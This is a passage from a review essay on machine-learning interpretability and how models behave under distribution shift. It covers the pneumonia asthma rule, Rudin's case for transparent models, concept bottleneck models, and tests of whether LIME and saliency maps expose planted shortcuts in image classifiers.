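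The other two models are more flexible. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, and a reader can plot each curve separately because the inputs never interact. Multivariate adaptive regression splines use simpler pieces, made of straight lines with a bend, but allow some inputs to interact through multiplication. Each model is simpler than the other in one respect, so they are hard to rank.

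Räz finds that interpretability falls as a model takes more inputs, grows larger, responds less linearly to a single input or combines inputs in more complicated ways. A model can do well on one of these factors and poorly on another, which makes it hard to assign a single score. He considers this variety harmless. Mathematicians prove theorems by many methods, yet they can check whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, a statistician can state clearly what a reader understands about a tree or a linear model, even if no single formula covers both. This is good support for the view that "interpretability" has several clear meanings and is not ill-defined.

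Räz gains this clarity by setting aside whether f matches the world. He agrees with Lipton that a linear model's dependence on the choice of features, which flipped the sign of the flu vaccine's weight, is a real problem, but he assigns it to a different topic, understanding the world through a model. That topic is the important one for judging how a model will do in new settings. Suppose two models of disease risk learned from patients aged 40 to 70. The linear one adds the same amount of risk for every decade up to 100, while a tree whose last split is at 65 gives everyone older the same risk. A reader can work out what both models will predict for a patient of 95 without knowing which prediction is closer to the truth.

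### Treating an interpretation as a hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, focused less on definitions than on how to do good science with interpretations. Their main requirement, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, was that claims be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show them to be wrong. They thought researchers too often relied on striking pictures and intuition instead of making claims that an experiment could refute.

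They show how to strengthen a claim using feature-selective neurons, the units of a network that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. The stronger claims involve ablation, or disabling part of a model to see how its behaviour changes.

| Strength | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing in particular |
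| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks will contain selective neurons | Finding none |
| Average | Ablating selective neurons lowers test accuracy | Accuracy stays the same |
| Strong | Ablating curve neurons lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are | No drop, or a drop unrelated to selectivity |

Leavitt and Morcos also state an alternative to the strong claim, which is that the network relies more on patterns of activity spread across many neurons. If so, removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons. An experimenter who runs both tests learns something whatever the results.

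Researchers had found neurons that responded to cat faces or human bodies, and some proposed such neurons as building blocks for understanding networks. Morcos and colleagues then found that image networks with more class-selective neurons did not generalise better to test images, and sometimes generalised worse. Later ablation studies, which remove neurons from a trained network, gave mixed results, and the method is limited because the network learned to work with those neurons present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks with a penalty for selectivity. Performance largely held up, some networks performed better, and in a follow-up study reducing selectivity made networks more robust to corrupted images. An interpretation that had looked convincing was therefore a poor guide to what makes a network perform well, including on altered data.

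Leavitt and Morcos also want researchers to check whether explanations help people. They cite Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017), who found that highlighting the important parts of an image or question did not help people predict a network's answers, and Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), who found only a weak benefit.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an interpretation should be reproducible, meaning that researchers reach the same account across runs and despite small changes to the input. The interpretation should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate failures.

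Their main example is a system that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be either masculine or feminine. In an imaginary training set, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the translation masculine and wonders whether it detects doctors, which would suggest a bias, or men, which would not. The table adds a woman teacher and a male nurse to their example.

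| Person in the sentence | In the training data? | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, doctor | Yes | Active | Active |
| Woman, teacher | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Woman, doctor | No | Active | Silent |
| Man, nurse | No | Silent | Active |

The two readings agree on everything in the training data and differ only on people outside it. A researcher therefore needs unfamiliar data to find out which reading is right, however much of the training data they examine.

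The example also shows that the requirements overlap. At one point, Lee and colleagues expect a reproducible interpretation to hold on out-of-distribution inputs, which would rule out one of the two readings. Later they write that both readings are reproducible and that only their predictions distinguish them. The second version is more useful because it separates agreement between researchers from success on new data.

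Current methods do poorly by these standards. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three requirements:

- Concept bottleneck models, which have to base their answers on concepts that experts chose, are falsifiable but not predictive.
- Probes, small classifiers that test what information a network's internal activity contains, clearly meet only the requirement of reproducibility.
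- Sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into a large set of candidate features, are not reproducible and only "maybe" meet the other two requirements.
- Attention maps, which show the parts of the input a model weights most heavily, meet none of the three.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they give little argument for some of them, though they do cite a concrete failure. A feature found in chat-style text seemed to control whether a language model refused a request, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

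### Distribution shift as the test

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) connect this standard to generalisation in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They discuss mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a trained neural network uses by studying its internal parts. An account of that algorithm can look right merely because researchers checked it on the data that suggested it. Biderman and colleagues propose testing it on data that differ in a controlled way, so that the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts do not. A correct account should also predict what the model does on those data.

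In the two-hospital example, an experimenter could swap the two scanner tags on every image from the first hospital. Accuracy should fall from 95% to 5% if the model uses only the tag and stay at 80% if it uses only the clinical sign, so a result of 60% would refute both accounts.

This changes the question Lipton raised. Instead of asking whether a model is interpretable, a researcher can ask whether inspecting it improves predictions of its behaviour on unfamiliar data. Suppose a developer forecasts the model's error at a new hospital twice, as g₀ before inspecting the model and as g₁ afterwards. The inspection has improved the forecast by

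|g₀ − R_Q(f)| − |g₁ − R_Q(f)|.

Model B has an error of 5% at the first hospital and 50% at the second, so a developer who relies on the test score underestimates the error at the second hospital by 45 percentage points. A developer who also reads the weights, and knows how the second hospital assigns its scanners, avoids this mistake and predicts the error correctly. Reading the weights doesn't improve the prediction for Model A, because its error is 20% at both hospitals and the test score is already accurate.

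The researcher can calculate this without defining interpretability. The same scale applies to a readable formula, a heat map and a diagram of a network's internal parts, whether Lipton would have called them transparency or post hoc explanation. It also applies to methods that involve no inspection, such as trying the model on a handful of patients from the new hospital.

The researcher still has to choose which models and settings to include, and the choice affects the answer. If every model in a study fails, someone who always expects failure will look skilled even if they learned nothing from inspecting the models. A fair study therefore needs some models that transfer well and some that do not. Its result also applies only to the kinds of shift it covered. A method that helps people foresee trouble with new scanners may not help with a new disease. "Unfamiliar data" thus needs defining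 as much as "interpretable" did, though researchers can define it by naming the hospitals, languages or years they mean.

A wrong forecast doesn't always refute the interpretation behind it, because the forecast also depends on an assumption about the new setting. A developer who correctly sees that Model B uses the tag, but wrongly assumes that the second hospital assigns scanners as the first does, will forecast an accuracy of 95%. Controlled shifts largely avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what changed. But they are more artificial than a real move between hospitals, so a method should pass both kinds of test.

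Biderman and colleagues treat prediction as necessary for understanding a model but not sufficient, since researchers can fit a curve to past results and extend it without knowing what produced them. Elsewhere in the paper, they illustrate scientific prediction with Charles Darwin, who saw an orchid whose nectar lay nearly 30 centimetres deep and reasoned that a moth with a long enough proboscis must exist to pollinate it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. A fitted curve with a good record might be enough for a hospital that only needs to know how often a model will be wrong, but Darwin's kind of prediction has an advantage when the new setting resembles nothing in the record, because it rests on a reason why the pattern should hold.

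### What a forecast leaves out

The predictive standard covers only some of the reasons people want interpretations. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) asks whether the explanations researchers produce let affected people, regulators and other outsiders understand, discuss and contest a model's decisions. An accurate forecast of the model's performance can't give them that ability. Even if a bank knows that its model will wrongly reject 4% of applicants in a new region, a rejected applicant still doesn't know whether she was wrongly rejected or how she could argue against the decision.

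Fleisher argues that people are owed reasons for how a system treats them, and sets two conditions: the stated reason must be the real one, and the person must be in a position to understand it. An engineer's analysis of a network's internal parts might predict errors very well but fail the second condition, because few applicants could follow it.

The two aims also differ on the first condition. An explanation used for forecasting can misdescribe the model as long as its forecasts stay accurate, just as the gas law is acceptable at low pressure. A bank gives an applicant a false reason if it tells her that her income was too low when the model rejected her for something that usually goes with low income. That explanation might still predict most of the model's decisions.

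## What does a transparent model reveal about new settings, and does it hold up better in them?

The best-known case for reading a model before using it comes from a University of Pittsburgh project in the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which people with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. They read one of their models and found a rule that would have put patients in danger.

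### The pneumonia project

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

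The researchers used each model to select the patients it rated safest, then counted how many of them had died. When about 30% of patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, for every model. The models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point whether 10% or 60% of patients were selected. The models differed much more in size. One used nine findings and ten numbers, while the neural network used all 46 findings and about 600 weights.

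*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural networks' AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these records, and 0.86 against 0.77 on the project's other dataset. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes a second set of 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home, and a neural network predicted best there too. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients.

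The reason was a rule that another of the models had learned. This model was a list of if-then statements. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues give the example "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk" in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). According to Caruana and colleagues, one rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Lipton later used this rule as an example. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent such patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

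The researchers already knew that their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, as Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997. They could not test this with records of hospital patients, and a trial that sent patients home at random would be unethical. The asthma rule identified a particular group for whom the assumption was probably false.

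The two 1990s papers list asthma as a variable but do not mention the rule, so the story depends on what Caruana, who had worked on the project, reported two decades later. The pattern itself is well supported, because a new model trained on the same records in 2015 also learned it. The cause is less certain, because Caruana and colleagues rely on medical knowledge to explain it and give no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how such patients fare without intensive care.

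The team could have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but nobody could tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home too. The readable rules exposed the asthma problem in the data, and the researchers inferred that the network had learned the same pattern. This is a reasonable guess, since both models learned from the same records.

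### Reading and editing an additive model

In 2015 the choice between accuracy and readability looked less stark. Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model, which draws a separate curve for each finding, and added terms for ten pairs of findings. If p is the probability of death, the model has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of death. The constant β sets the average risk, each fᵢ is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each fᵢⱼ is a small heat map for a pair such as age and cancer. Everything the model does to a patient's risk appears in one of these pictures. The researchers compared it with other methods on the pneumonia records, and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

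| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single findings | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison does not include a neural network, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes the additive model as matching the accuracy of the best networks from the 1990s.

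The new model also gave asthma a negative term. To see what a doctor can do about it, suppose a patient has asthma and all the other terms sum to zero. The baseline log-odds of −2.2 correspond to a risk of p = 1/(1 + e^2.2), or about 10%, which is close to the average in the data.

| Asthma term | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | −2.7 | 6% |
| Deleted | −2.2 | 10% |
| +0.5, set by a doctor | −1.7 | 15% |
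| +1.1, set by a doctor | −1.1 | 25% |

Deleting the term takes a few seconds and stops the model from treating asthma as protective. The model then predicts a risk of 10%, but that figure ignores asthma. The risk for a person with asthma who stays at home might be 15% or 25%. No one can tell which from the hospital records, so a doctor who redraws the term needs another source for the number.

The repair would also lower the model's score on an ordinary test. Suppose the test data include 1,000 such patients, all treated in hospital, and 60 of them die. The original model predicts 60 deaths and the edited one predicts 100. A developer who judged the edit by this score would undo it, although the edited model is safer for deciding whom to send home.

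Reading the model also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit the terms for these conditions if further investigation confirmed it.

### What the reader has to know already

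The curves showed oddities in the records that could cause errors at other hospitals. About 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the database stored normal and missing values as zero, and it contained no rates between 40 and 120. If another hospital connected its heart monitors to the model, most of its patients would fall in a range where the model had no data. A held-out test would not reveal this problem because its patients' records use the same coding.

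A blood test for urea nitrogen, which can reveal kidney damage, raises a similar problem. The model lowered its risk estimate for patients who had no result, probably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked healthy. At a hospital that rarely orders the test, it would lower the estimate by the same amount for very sick patients. In both cases, a reader can use the curve to decide what to ask the new hospital, but only if they know how hospitals record heart rates or order tests.

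Some features of a curve are harder to interpret. Predicted risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement, through changes in activity, insurance or how soon people seek care. If so, it might move or disappear in a country with a different retirement age and health system. The second jump might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the sample, and the curve would look the same in both cases.

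Correlated findings add to the uncertainty. Suppose that every asthma patient in the training records also had an inhaler prescription recorded. Any pair of terms that adds up to −0.5 would then fit equally well. Training might put −0.5 on asthma and nothing on the inhaler, or the reverse, or −0.25 on each. At a hospital that doesn't record prescriptions, the same patient would have a predicted risk of 6%, 10% or 8%. Deleting the asthma term would remove all, none or half of the problem. Retraining without asthma would not be safe either, because the model could assign the same effect to the inhaler.

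Missing variables are a worse problem, because the model has no curve for them. The key fact missing from the records was how aggressively each patient would have been treated at another hospital or at home. A doctor could supply it for asthma because the danger is common knowledge. But suppose another condition raises the log-odds of death by 1.5 without special care, and by only 0.5 with the care hospitals give. The model would show a positive term, as a doctor would expect, so nobody would object. Yet it would predict a 15% risk for a patient whose risk at home was 33%. The asthma rule was easy to catch because treatment had worked well enough to reverse the term's sign.

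### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should build an interpretable model from the start instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards.

Rudin first argues that transparent models are often as accurate as complex ones. When the data come as a table of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well after careful preparation. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair tickets and accounts for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data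 and trying again improved performance much more. This is evidence that readable results help developers repair a model.

The pneumonia results fit this argument, and so does a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which, Rudin reports, interpretable models performed no differently from explained black boxes. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more when the inputs are raw pixels or sound recordings.

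Rudin also suggests why so many problems might have models that are both accurate and simple. When data are limited, many models usually score almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. She hypothesises that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Models that score equally well on familiar data can still perform differently elsewhere, so a simple model from the set is not guaranteed to work well at another hospital. But an expert can choose among the models in the set, which Rudin considers an advantage because the expert can add constraints without losing accuracy. Whether this choice helps depends on what the expert knows about the new setting.

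Rudin's second argument concerns faithfulness: a transparent model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it. The post hoc explanations she mainly has in mind are separate models that imitate the original. If such a model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user doesn't know which cases those are.

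This objection is decisive for a defendant who needs to know the reason for one decision, but weaker for someone forecasting average accuracy over many cases. If two yes-or-no models agree on 90% of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most ten percentage points. A developer who could work out that the imitation would be 70% accurate at a new hospital could therefore infer that the original would be between 60% and 80% accurate there, provided the two models still agreed on 90% of patients. An agreement rate measured at the first hospital doesn't establish that they would.

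High agreement is also weak evidence of which features the original uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its links with age and criminal history. An imitation can reproduce a score's outputs using a feature that the score does not use. If that feature were race, the imitation would mispredict the score in a county where race and criminal history were related differently.

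COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. Rudin sets it beside a model that a computer found by searching for the best short list of rules. This model predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

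COMPAS and the short list had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. A reader of the list can see that it would label more people as dangerous in a county where police make more arrests for minor offences, and that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. However, a comparison in one county doesn't show which would stay accurate in another.

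COMPAS differs slightly from the neural network in the pneumonia project. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, so the obstacle is commercial secrecy. Publishing the network's 600 weights, by contrast, would not help a doctor much.

Her last, practical objection to explanations is that when an explained model fails, developers must troubleshoot two models, because the fault may lie in the original or in the model that imitates it. Suppose a heat map indicates that a network relies on the lungs, and the network then fails at a new hospital. The network may have relied on the lungs as indicated, but the disease looks different at the new hospital, or the heat map may have been wrong. Someone who reads a transparent model can rule out the second possibility, although they may still have misjudged conditions at the hospital.

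Rudin's argument leaves room for explanations to help. She says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem with the X-ray network of Zech and colleagues, which had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images. The researchers did notice the problem, even though their model was an opaque neural network.

### Transparency in medical images

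A list of rules is no use for X-rays, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. In the work on medical models mentioned earlier, the philosopher Thomas Grote nevertheless considers interpretability by design a more promising answer to opacity than post hoc explanation or relying on a model's proven record. If a model based its predictions on medical concepts, a radiologist could say whether those concepts still applied at another hospital.

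Rudin describes one way to build a transparent model for images. A network trained to recognise birds stores parts of its training pictures as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It classifies a new picture by comparing parts of it with these prototypes and adding up the similarities. These comparisons are the network's actual calculation. Networks built this way were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from.

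The network shows which parts of two images it matched, but not what made them similar. It may match two heads because of their shape, colour or lighting, and the matched pictures look equally convincing in each case. Rudin herself writes, of one example, that the network "seems to be comparing" the heads. A medical version might match two patches of lung because both contain a tumour or because both came from the same scanner, and the radiologist would need further tests to tell which. The model is therefore only partly transparent, and it leaves out information the radiologist would need to judge whether it will work with a different scanner.

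### Why simplicity could help or hurt

Whether transparent models perform better in new settings is a separate question from how well we can judge them. Many people intuitively expect them to, because a simple model has less room to learn accidental patterns.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out when this is true on familiar data. They avoid defining interpretability. They suppose that somebody has already marked certain models as interpretable, and ask what happens when training may choose only from those. If H is the set of models that training may choose from and f is the one it picks, the error splits into two parts:

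R(f) = min R(h) over all h in H + the extra error from choosing with limited data.

Shrinking H can only raise the first part or leave it unchanged, because the best model may no longer be available. It tends to reduce the second, because there are fewer ways to be misled by chance. Invented figures show how the balance can tip:

| Training records | Interpretable models only | All models |
|---|---|---|
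| 500 | 12% + 1% = 13% | 10% + 5% = 15% |
| 50,000 | 12% + 0.1% = 12.1% | 10% + 0.5% = 10.5% |

Restricting the choice to interpretable models improves accuracy with 500 records but reduces it with 50,000. If one of the interpretable models is as accurate as the best of all models, the restriction does not reduce accuracy at any sample size. Rudin expects this to be common.

Both parts of this sum refer to the distribution that produced the training data. A new hospital has a different distribution, and the best model for one may be poor for the other. In the two-hospital example, restricting training to single-cue formulas, the simplest kind, would still select the model that reads the scanner tag. Restricting training to clinical signs would exclude that model, and would work as well for a large neural network as for a short formula, provided the network never received the tag. Choosing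 a helpful restriction requires knowing which cues will stop working, and simplicity alone doesn't provide that knowledge.

### Accuracy after a shift

The readmission study gives a small piece of direct evidence. Caruana and colleagues trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 patients from the same hospital in 2013. The additive model with pairwise interactions and the boosted trees nearly tied, at 0.7833 and 0.7835, and logistic regression, the simplest model, was clearly worst. The shift between years was probably mild, and without scores for held-out patients from the earlier years, nobody can tell whose performance fell more. The additive model also had more than 4,000 terms, so a doctor could read any single term but could hardly take in the whole model.

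*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, of 16 methods on 216 real datasets. The task was to predict a number in 137 of the datasets and a yes-or-no answer in the other 79. Four methods can do both tasks and are counted twice in the 16. The methods ranged from linear regression and decision trees to symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, and explainable boosting machines, a later version of Caruana's additive model.

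The researchers created shifts by changing the mix of answers. For numerical tasks, they divided the data into quarters by the size of the answer, trained models on three quarters and tested them on the fourth. For yes-or-no tasks, they changed the share of "yes" cases in the test data by up to a factor of two.

On the numerical tasks, explainable boosting machines, symbolic regression and an additive neural network stayed at the top of the rankings, while decision trees and polynomial regression fell. Lasso, a linear method that sets many of its weights to zero, held up comparatively well. On the yes-or-no tasks, the methods overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues could not rank them clearly, though the boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes did poorly.

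The way these models calculate predictions may explain part of the fall. A decision tree predicts an average of prices in its training data, so a tree trained on homes that sold for up to $300,000 can never predict more than that, and its predictions for more expensive homes will all be too low. A straight line can keep rising beyond the training range. A polynomial can too, but a curve that fits well inside that range may bend sharply outside it. The limit on trees can't be the whole explanation, since the boosting machines also build their curves from small trees and yet remained the best performers.

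A reader who knew how a tree works could have predicted, without seeing any results, that it would have trouble with expensive houses. Transparency helps in judging a model in this way, although the transparent model also performed worse here.

The study cannot show whether transparent models transfer better than opaque ones, because it tested only interpretable methods. Billa and colleagues also report the effect of the shift mainly through rankings, which do not show how much accuracy each method lost. A test set made by removing a quarter of the answers is also unlike a move to another hospital, where scanners, patients and doctors' habits may all change together.

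Billa and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two readable methods would do better on a dataset, based on properties such as the dataset's size and how closely it followed a straight line. For numerical tasks, this worked fairly well on familiar data but less well after the shift, so a developer had weaker grounds for choosing between the methods once the data changed.

Two studies described earlier also show no consistent advantage for simpler models. D'Amour and colleagues' readable genetic scores transferred unevenly. In the liver study, the random forest handled a new scanner less well than the neural network did, though neither model was transparent.

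### Concept bottleneck models

The clearest result in favour of a more transparent design comes from a study of bird photographs. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict concepts a person can check, such as wing colour or beak shape, and then name the species from those concepts alone. A standard network was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs.

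The researchers then cut the birds out of their pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species always appeared against the same kind of scene, so a model could identify the species from the background alone. For the test, they changed which background went with each species. The standard network misidentified about 63% of the birds, and the concept models misidentified between 48% and 50%.

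Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. If 40 species have black wings, black wings appear against 40 kinds of background during training, so the background predicts wing colour poorly. It still perfectly predicts species, which the standard network had to identify. The advantage therefore depended on the choice of concepts. If all the black-winged birds had appeared over water, the concept model could have used the water too. Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

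The concept models also had an advantage unrelated to their readability, because their training data included labels for concepts as well as species and so gave them more information about each bird. The experiment shows that learning shared concepts can protect a model from one kind of shortcut, but it doesn't establish how much of the protection came from forcing the answer through a readable layer. The protection was also far from complete, since the models still misidentified about half the birds.

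Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) later showed, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, that the concept predictions in the readable layer can carry information beyond the concepts they name. A network usually passes on a probability instead of a yes or no. It might give 0.83 for "black wings" when the background is forest and 0.87 when it is water. A person would read both as "yes", but the next stage can use the difference to tell which background is present.

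This leakage matters most when the data change. Concept models are attractive partly because an expert can correct a mistaken concept and let the model recalculate its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that in leading concept models such corrections did not improve accuracy as they should on out-of-distribution images. A radiologist using one of these models at a second hospital could correct every concept and still get the wrong diagnosis, because the model also uses information that none of the concept names describe. The paper proposes a model that uses the leaked information only when an input resembles the training data, and this model did better on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

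## Can post hoc explanations show that a model relies on a shortcut?

Many developers cannot choose a transparent model because they receive a network that someone else trained, as did the engineer whose knee X-ray network relies on a hospital tag. To test whether post hoc explanations help here, researchers have planted a shortcut in training data, so that they know what the model relies on, and then checked whether anyone can discover it from the explanations.

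### How the main methods work

Gradient saliency is the simplest kind of feature attribution. If f(x) is the network's score for one answer, such as "arthritis", and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, the importance of that pixel is

|∂f/∂xᵢ|,

which is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter or darker. Plotting these values for every pixel gives a heat map. Several refinements exist. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many slightly noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

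Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with some patches greyed out, and records the black box's output for each copy. It then looks for a simple model that reproduces those outputs:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the black box, G is a set of simple models such as linear ones, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. For images, the penalty simply rules out any g that uses more than a fixed number of patches. L measures how much g disagrees with f near the image x:

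L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is one of the altered copies, z′ lists the patches it still contains, and πₓ(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weights in g are the explanation.

Suppose a knee X-ray has just two patches, the joint and a corner with a tag, and the network gives these invented outputs for "arthritis":

| Joint visible | Tag visible | Output |
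|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| No | Yes | 0.93 |
| Yes | No | 0.10 |
| No | No | 0.08 |

The model g = 0.08 + 0.02·joint + 0.85·tag fits all four outputs exactly, and its weights show that the network relies on the tag. The explanation works because the tag has its own patch. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because removing any one patch doesn't remove the tone.

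Concept activation measures a model's dependence on something a person can name. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and others that don't. Each image produces a list of internal values h at some layer of the network, and a linear classifier learns the direction v that separates the two groups. The sensitivity of answer k to the concept is then

∇fₖ(h) · v,

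which is positive if moving the internal values towards "tag" raises the score for k. TCAV is the best-known version of this method.

The last method estimates how much the model's error on a test image would change if a particular training image had counted for more during training, and ranks the training images by that estimate. If the highest-ranked images for a tagged knee all have tags too, the network may be relying on the tag.

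### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations can expose a shortcut comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made bad. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

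| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the shortcut was easy to find. Snow is easy to recognise, and both errors pointed to it, so nearly half of the students had thought of it before they saw an explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the fall in trust might mean that explanations help people recognise a bad model, or just that they make people warier of any model.

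Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to predicting how a model will perform in a new setting. The researchers trained two classifiers to tell whether a text was about Christianity or atheism. They trained one on posts from online discussion groups, and the other on the same posts after removing many features that would not generalise. They then tested both on websites about the two subjects.

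| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The word "Posting", which came from the headers, appeared in 22% of the original training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, and asked them to compare explanations of the two classifiers and say which would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the right one, even though the other had better held-out scores.

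So explanations can help people choose between models before seeing any results from the new setting. However, "Posting" is about as conspicuous a shortcut as the snow, because it plainly has nothing to do with religion. The participants also chose between only two models, and they would not have learned from picking the better one that it would be wrong on almost a third of the websites.

### Planting shortcuts without telling the user

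Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They had networks estimate a child's stage of growth from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and classify photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set of images, they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

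To confirm what each network had learned, they took images that lacked the shortcut and that the network did not assign to the linked class, added the shortcut, and measured the share that switched to that class. They counted a network as shortcut-reliant if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

They then used three measures to compare explanations:

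- The known-signal measure uses images that contain the shortcut. It shows how closely the shortcut-reliant network's explanation matches an ideal one that highlights only the shortcut.
- The unknown-signal measure uses ordinary images without the shortcut. If the two networks' explanations look alike, a user who sees only such images has little chance of noticing a problem.
- The false-alarm measure uses images with the shortcut. If the explanations look alike, the normal network will seem to rely on the shortcut too. A variant compares the normal network's explanation with the ideal one.

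For heat maps, the researchers used a similarity index that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the scores for plain gradient saliency with the hospital tag:

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the tag when the network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
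| Similarity of the two networks' maps on ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
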